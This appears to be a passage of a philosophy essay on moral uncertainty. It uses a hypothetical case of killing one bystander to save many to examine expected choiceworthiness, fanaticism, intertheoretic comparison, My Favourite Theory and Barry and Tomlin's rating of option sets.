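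Janik might want to give absolutism more credence when he thinks about torture than when he thinks about war. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on aligning AI systems with human values, warns that if credences shift with the context, many decision rules can favour an act that every theory rates below an alternative. For example, a utilitarian theory might rate giving money at 10 and giving blood at 11, while a Kantian theory rates them at 1 and 2. Both theories favour giving blood. But someone who relied on the utilitarian theory when thinking about money, and on the Kantian theory when thinking about blood, would rate money at 10 and blood at 2, and so would favour giving money.

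### When the rating is infinite

An absolutist may object that −1,000 is not low enough. If no number of lives could justify the killing, perhaps its rating should be minus infinity. But then, as with uncertain facts, the slightest chance of breaking the rule outweighs everything else, and Janik would have to let the bomb go off however small his credence in absolutism.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this problem, which philosophers call fanaticism, with the example of Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism, which gives the lie a value of +9.99, but he has a 1% credence in a view that forbids lying absolutely. If that view gives the lie a value of minus infinity, then under the rule he should not lie, which seems absurd.

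The infinite rating also stops the rule from working. Doug should have at least a tiny credence in a view on which it is absolutely wrong to let the ten people die. Both of his options then have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity, so he can't use the rule to choose between them.

The philosopher Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested either accepting the strange advice or criticising Doug for having more than an infinitesimal credence in such an extreme view. MacAskill and colleagues reject both replies. Accepting the advice doesn't help when the rule gives none. A credence of zero would mean that no evidence could change Doug's mind, not even God announcing that absolutism was true. They think even an infinitesimal credence would be overconfident, since Kant and Anscombe, on some readings, were absolutists.

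Their main answer is that the problem also arises outside morality. A tiny chance that only churchgoers enter an infinitely good heaven raises it too, and they expect the best solution to that case to work for moral doubts as well. They may be right, but they admit nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution.

Ignoring very small probabilities won't help Janik, whose 10% credence isn't small, and it may not help Doug either. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that people who refuse to let tiny chances of enormous benefits determine their choices face worse problems, such as having to rank their options differently because of events in ancient Egypt. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog 2025) argues that the fanatical view still dominates for someone who is unsure about fanaticism.

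### Where do the theories agree?

Doug's infinite rating depends on assuming that utilitarians and absolutists agree about how much saving a life matters. MacAskill and colleagues point out that one could instead assume they agree about how bad it is to lie. Absolutists would then treat saving a life as infinitely less important than utilitarians do, so it could only break ties.

This greatly changes the result for Janik. Suppose killing one person rates −1 on both views, and absolutists give almost no weight to the lives he saves. The expected choiceworthiness of killing the bystander to save just two people is then 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8, so he should kill her.

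MacAskill and colleagues find it more natural to assume that the theories agree about saving lives, but they aren't certain, so they let Doug divide his credence in utilitarianism between the two comparisons. On their figures, he should lie if his credence in the version that agrees with absolutists about lying is at least a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism. This is sensible advice for Doug. But by the same method, if Janik moves just 1% of his credence to the version of the life-counting view that agrees with absolutists about killing, he should kill the bystander to save a dozen people. Whether he should kill to save two people, only to save at least twelve, or never depends on a comparison about which neither absolutists nor utilitarians have a settled view.

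### Is there a common scale?

A finite rating also requires a comparison between moral theories. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, considers someone evenly divided between Kantianism and utilitarianism who could push a large man in front of a trolley to save others. If she should weigh the two theories against each other, it seems there must be a number of lives saved, such as 27.38, at which the utilitarian reasons outweigh the Kantian ones. Tarsney asks what could make that number correct and how anyone could discover it. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *Against Moral Hedging*, thinks such comparisons are meaningless.

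MacAskill and colleagues reply that every theory with numerical ratings places acts on the same scale of choiceworthiness. A view that puts killing at −1,000 and one that puts it at −2,000 are therefore different theories, even if both forbid every killing of an innocent person. Janik has to divide his credence between them, using the kinds of intuition and argument that people use to choose between moral theories generally. If he gives each 5%, his breaking point rises from 113 to 168.

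It is hard to see what could count as evidence for one of these theories over the other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry. Both theories forbid exactly the same acts, so judgments about which killings are wrong cannot favor either one. Janik could consult his intuitions about what to do when unsure, but he wanted the ratings to help him decide that.

Tarsney thinks theories are comparable when they have enough in common. He describes David, who is certain that some form of absolutism is true and that he must avoid any act with more than a 50% chance of breaking an absolute rule. David can save ten people by killing Thomas, who is about to kill them. David is unsure whether Thomas means any harm, and also whether the rule protects people who are dangerous through no fault of their own. Tarsney thinks David can treat the two doubts alike. If David is 70% sure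 that Thomas is innocent and, independently, 70% sure that the rule protects such people, the chance that killing Thomas would break it is 49%. That is below the 50% limit, so David may kill him. Janik can't use this method, because absolutism and the life-counting view don't share a limit of this kind.

Jennifer Carr proposes avoiding the problem by calculating expected value without using theories. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty Without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that someone who does this may still have to justify comparisons of value. Janik could ignore absolutism and ask only how bad it might be to kill the bystander, but he would still need a reason to choose −1,000 as the value.

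### Does a finite rating misrepresent absolutism?

The rating of −1,000 represents absolutism accurately in one respect. It doesn't improve as the number of people saved goes up, so if Janik were certain of absolutism, he would never kill an innocent person. An infinite rating may be less accurate, because it makes lying as bad as murder if both are absolutely wrong, and it makes two murders no worse than one.

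But using −1,000 also sets how much the wrongness of killing counts against the reasons in a rival theory, and absolutists make no claim about that. They say that saving lives can't justify murder, but not how much weight their view should have for someone who thinks it is probably false.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, traces both the problem of comparison and the problem of infinite ratings to how people assign values to their options. On Makins's approach, Janik should ask how much he would want to spare the bystander, supposing that absolutism is true, rather than how much value absolutists would give to sparing her. The rating would then describe Janik's own attitudes, so it couldn't misrepresent absolutism. The ratings would also all be one person's, which makes them easier to compare. But a callous man who wouldn't much mind killing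 her even if absolutism were true would have a lower breaking point than Janik, and it is hard to believe that his callousness gives him a better reason to kill.

Another option is to assign no numbers to absolutism. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that it may only rank acts from better to worse, without measuring how much worse one is than another. They would then combine the theories' rankings by the Borda rule, a voting method that gives each option points for every option ranked below it. Each theory's points are weighted by Janik's credence in it. This prevents a small credence in absolutism from deciding every case, but it can give absolutism too little influence. With only two options, the theory Janik finds more credible always prevails, so under this rule he should kill the bystander to save two people.

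*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks moral theories by priority for machines planning under moral uncertainty, and uses a lower-ranked theory only to break ties. In its example, someone could steal insulin, which is best by utilitarian standards, or wait, which is best by absolutist ones. If people give priority to the theory they believe more, this method also implies that Janik should kill the bystander to save two.

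### Following the likeliest theory

Janik could act on whichever theory he finds most plausible. The philosopher Ted Lockhart called this approach My Favourite Theory, and it needs no comparisons between theories. *Moral Uncertainty and Permissibility* (Barry and Tomlin 2016) argues against it with a case in which Sue sees ten people drowning. She has a 51% credence in a consequentialist theory and a 49% credence in a theory that gives great weight to not harming people. A rating of 0 means that the act is permissible.

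| Sue's options | Consequentialist theory (51%) | Theory against harming (49%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one person to save ten | 0 | −20 | −9.8 |
| Mildly harm one person to save eight | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Do nothing | −20 | 0 | −10.2 |

Under My Favourite Theory, Sue should kill someone, even though she thinks there is almost a 50% chance that this is seriously wrong. Barry and Tomlin think she should cause the mild harm instead, even though she is certain that it is wrong. This is no more paradoxical than the doctor Jill choosing a drug she knows isn't the best.

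The likeliest theory may also be one that Janik thinks is probably false. Suppose he has a 40% credence in absolutism and a 20% credence in each of three threshold views, with thresholds of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 lives. Absolutism is his favourite theory, so he must not kill the bystander to save a million people, although he is 60% sure that it would be permissible. If he counted the threshold views as versions of a single theory, he could kill her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the approach is sensitive to how people count theories, and it seems arbitrary for her life to depend on that.

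### Should moral doubts count at all?

Moral hedging means taking account of how much is at stake in each moral theory one thinks might be true. Harman's *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* describes a person in a situation like Janik's. This person is 90% sure that an act is required and that failing to do it would be a minor wrong, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the act is deeply wrong. It may seem that the person should hedge by not acting.

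Harman rejects this conclusion. On her view, what people ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on their beliefs about the facts, but not on their beliefs about moral principles. Otherwise, she argues, ignorance of basic moral principles would be an excuse, and it isn't. A torturer who feels certain that his prisoners don't matter is still to blame. The philosopher Brian Weatherson adds that a good person cares about other people, not about doing whatever turns out to be right. On this view, Janik should think about the bystander and the people near the bomb, not about his own moral record.

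Absolutists have a good reason to agree with Harman that moral doubts are irrelevant. If they are irrelevant and absolutism is true, an absolutist who is only 99% confident in absolutism must still refuse to kill one person to save 100,000.

But Harman's view doesn't help Janik decide. It tells him only what he already knew, that he must never kill the bystander if absolutism is true and should kill her to save two people if the life-counting view is true. He may also care about the bystander for her own sake and be unsure what he owes her. Tarsney also argues that there is no clear line between moral and factual doubts. For example, someone may be unsure whether a fetus is a person, and it would be strange if their reasons for caution depended on whether that doubt is moral or factual.

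### Choosing a set of options

Hedging raises a further problem when one theory forbids an act that another merely permits. Suppose that 1,000 people are in danger and Janik divides his credence between absolutism and a threshold view on which he may kill the bystander to save them but doesn't have to. Both views permit sparing her. If his only aim is to minimise his risk of acting wrongly, he must therefore spare her, however small his credence in absolutism.

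Barry and Tomlin think this way of reasoning demands too much. In another of their cases, Sue has received $30,000. She is 99% sure that she may do whatever she likes with it, but has a 1% credence in Peter Singer's view that she must give it all to the poor. Only giving it all away is certain to be permissible, so this reasoning would require her to do so to avoid a tiny risk of a minor wrong. They argue that this leaves out the choice that many non-consequentialists think morality should allow people.

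They therefore propose rating sets of options. In their illustration, a consequentialist theory requires option A, rates B at −1 and C at −20, and rates a set by the average rating of its members. A more permissive theory allows all three options and gives a negative rating to any set that leaves people too little choice.

| What the person may do | Consequentialist theory (40%) | Permissive theory (60%) | Overall rating |
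|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 | −10 | −6 |
| A or B | −0.5 | −2 | −1.4 |
| A, B or C | −7 | 0 | −2.8 |

The set containing A and B does best, so the person may choose either, although neither theory permits exactly those two.

We can apply this to Janik, who has 10% credence in absolutism and 90% in the threshold view. A set that lets him either kill or spare the bystander has an average rating of −500 if absolutism is true, which contributes −50 to the total. The set scores higher than a requirement to spare her only if the lack of choice rates −56 or worse on the threshold view. It isn't clear how he could tell whether it does, so he still needs a way to compare theories. Barry and Tomlin say their approach makes this problem harder, and they present the approach as promising but incomplete.

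The averaging is also a weakness, because it makes killing the bystander easier to justify when Janik has more ways to spare her, and it shouldn't. Suppose Janik can spare her by standing still, sitting down or whistling. If killing her is one of four permitted options, the average is −250 instead of −500, and it is enough for the lack of choice to rate −28.

### A moral rule or a policy?

Suppose Janik resolves never to kill an innocent person unless doing so would save at least 113 people. MacAskill and colleagues would call following this resolution "appropriate", meaning that a rational and morally conscientious person with his options and beliefs would prefer it. On this account, the resolution is his policy for acting while he doesn't know which moral rule is true, and he would drop it if he found out.

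Barry and Tomlin think that the guidance is itself moral. In their example, George and Fred do the same wrong thing. Fred reasonably has no idea that it is wrong, but George strongly suspects that it is and has many alternatives. Barry and Tomlin think George commits a further moral error. This is plausible, but it supports a rule against moral recklessness, and under that rule 113 is not a moral boundary, just as a safe speed in fog is not one.

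Someone can also adopt a rule without exceptions out of caution. MacAskill and colleagues quote an encyclical in which Pope John Paul II held that the mere probability that a human person is involved would justify an absolute prohibition on killing embryos. But caution doesn't always favour prohibition. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people who recommend vegetarianism as the safe choice overlook the view that it is good to bring animals with happy lives into existence. Janik has no safe choice in his original case either, because letting 113 people die may be a far worse wrong than killing one.

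We also can't infer the bystander's rights from his policy. If she has an absolute right not to be killed, he infringes it by killing her to save 113 people, even if he has followed the best policy for someone with his doubts. If she has no absolute right, his refusal to kill her to save 112 people doesn't give her one.

A person who denies that any right is absolute could therefore resolve never to murder anyone, because she thinks absolutism might be true and she will probably never be able to save enough lives to reach her breaking point. This would mean only that she isn't confident enough in any exception to act on it, not that she believes murder is always wrong.
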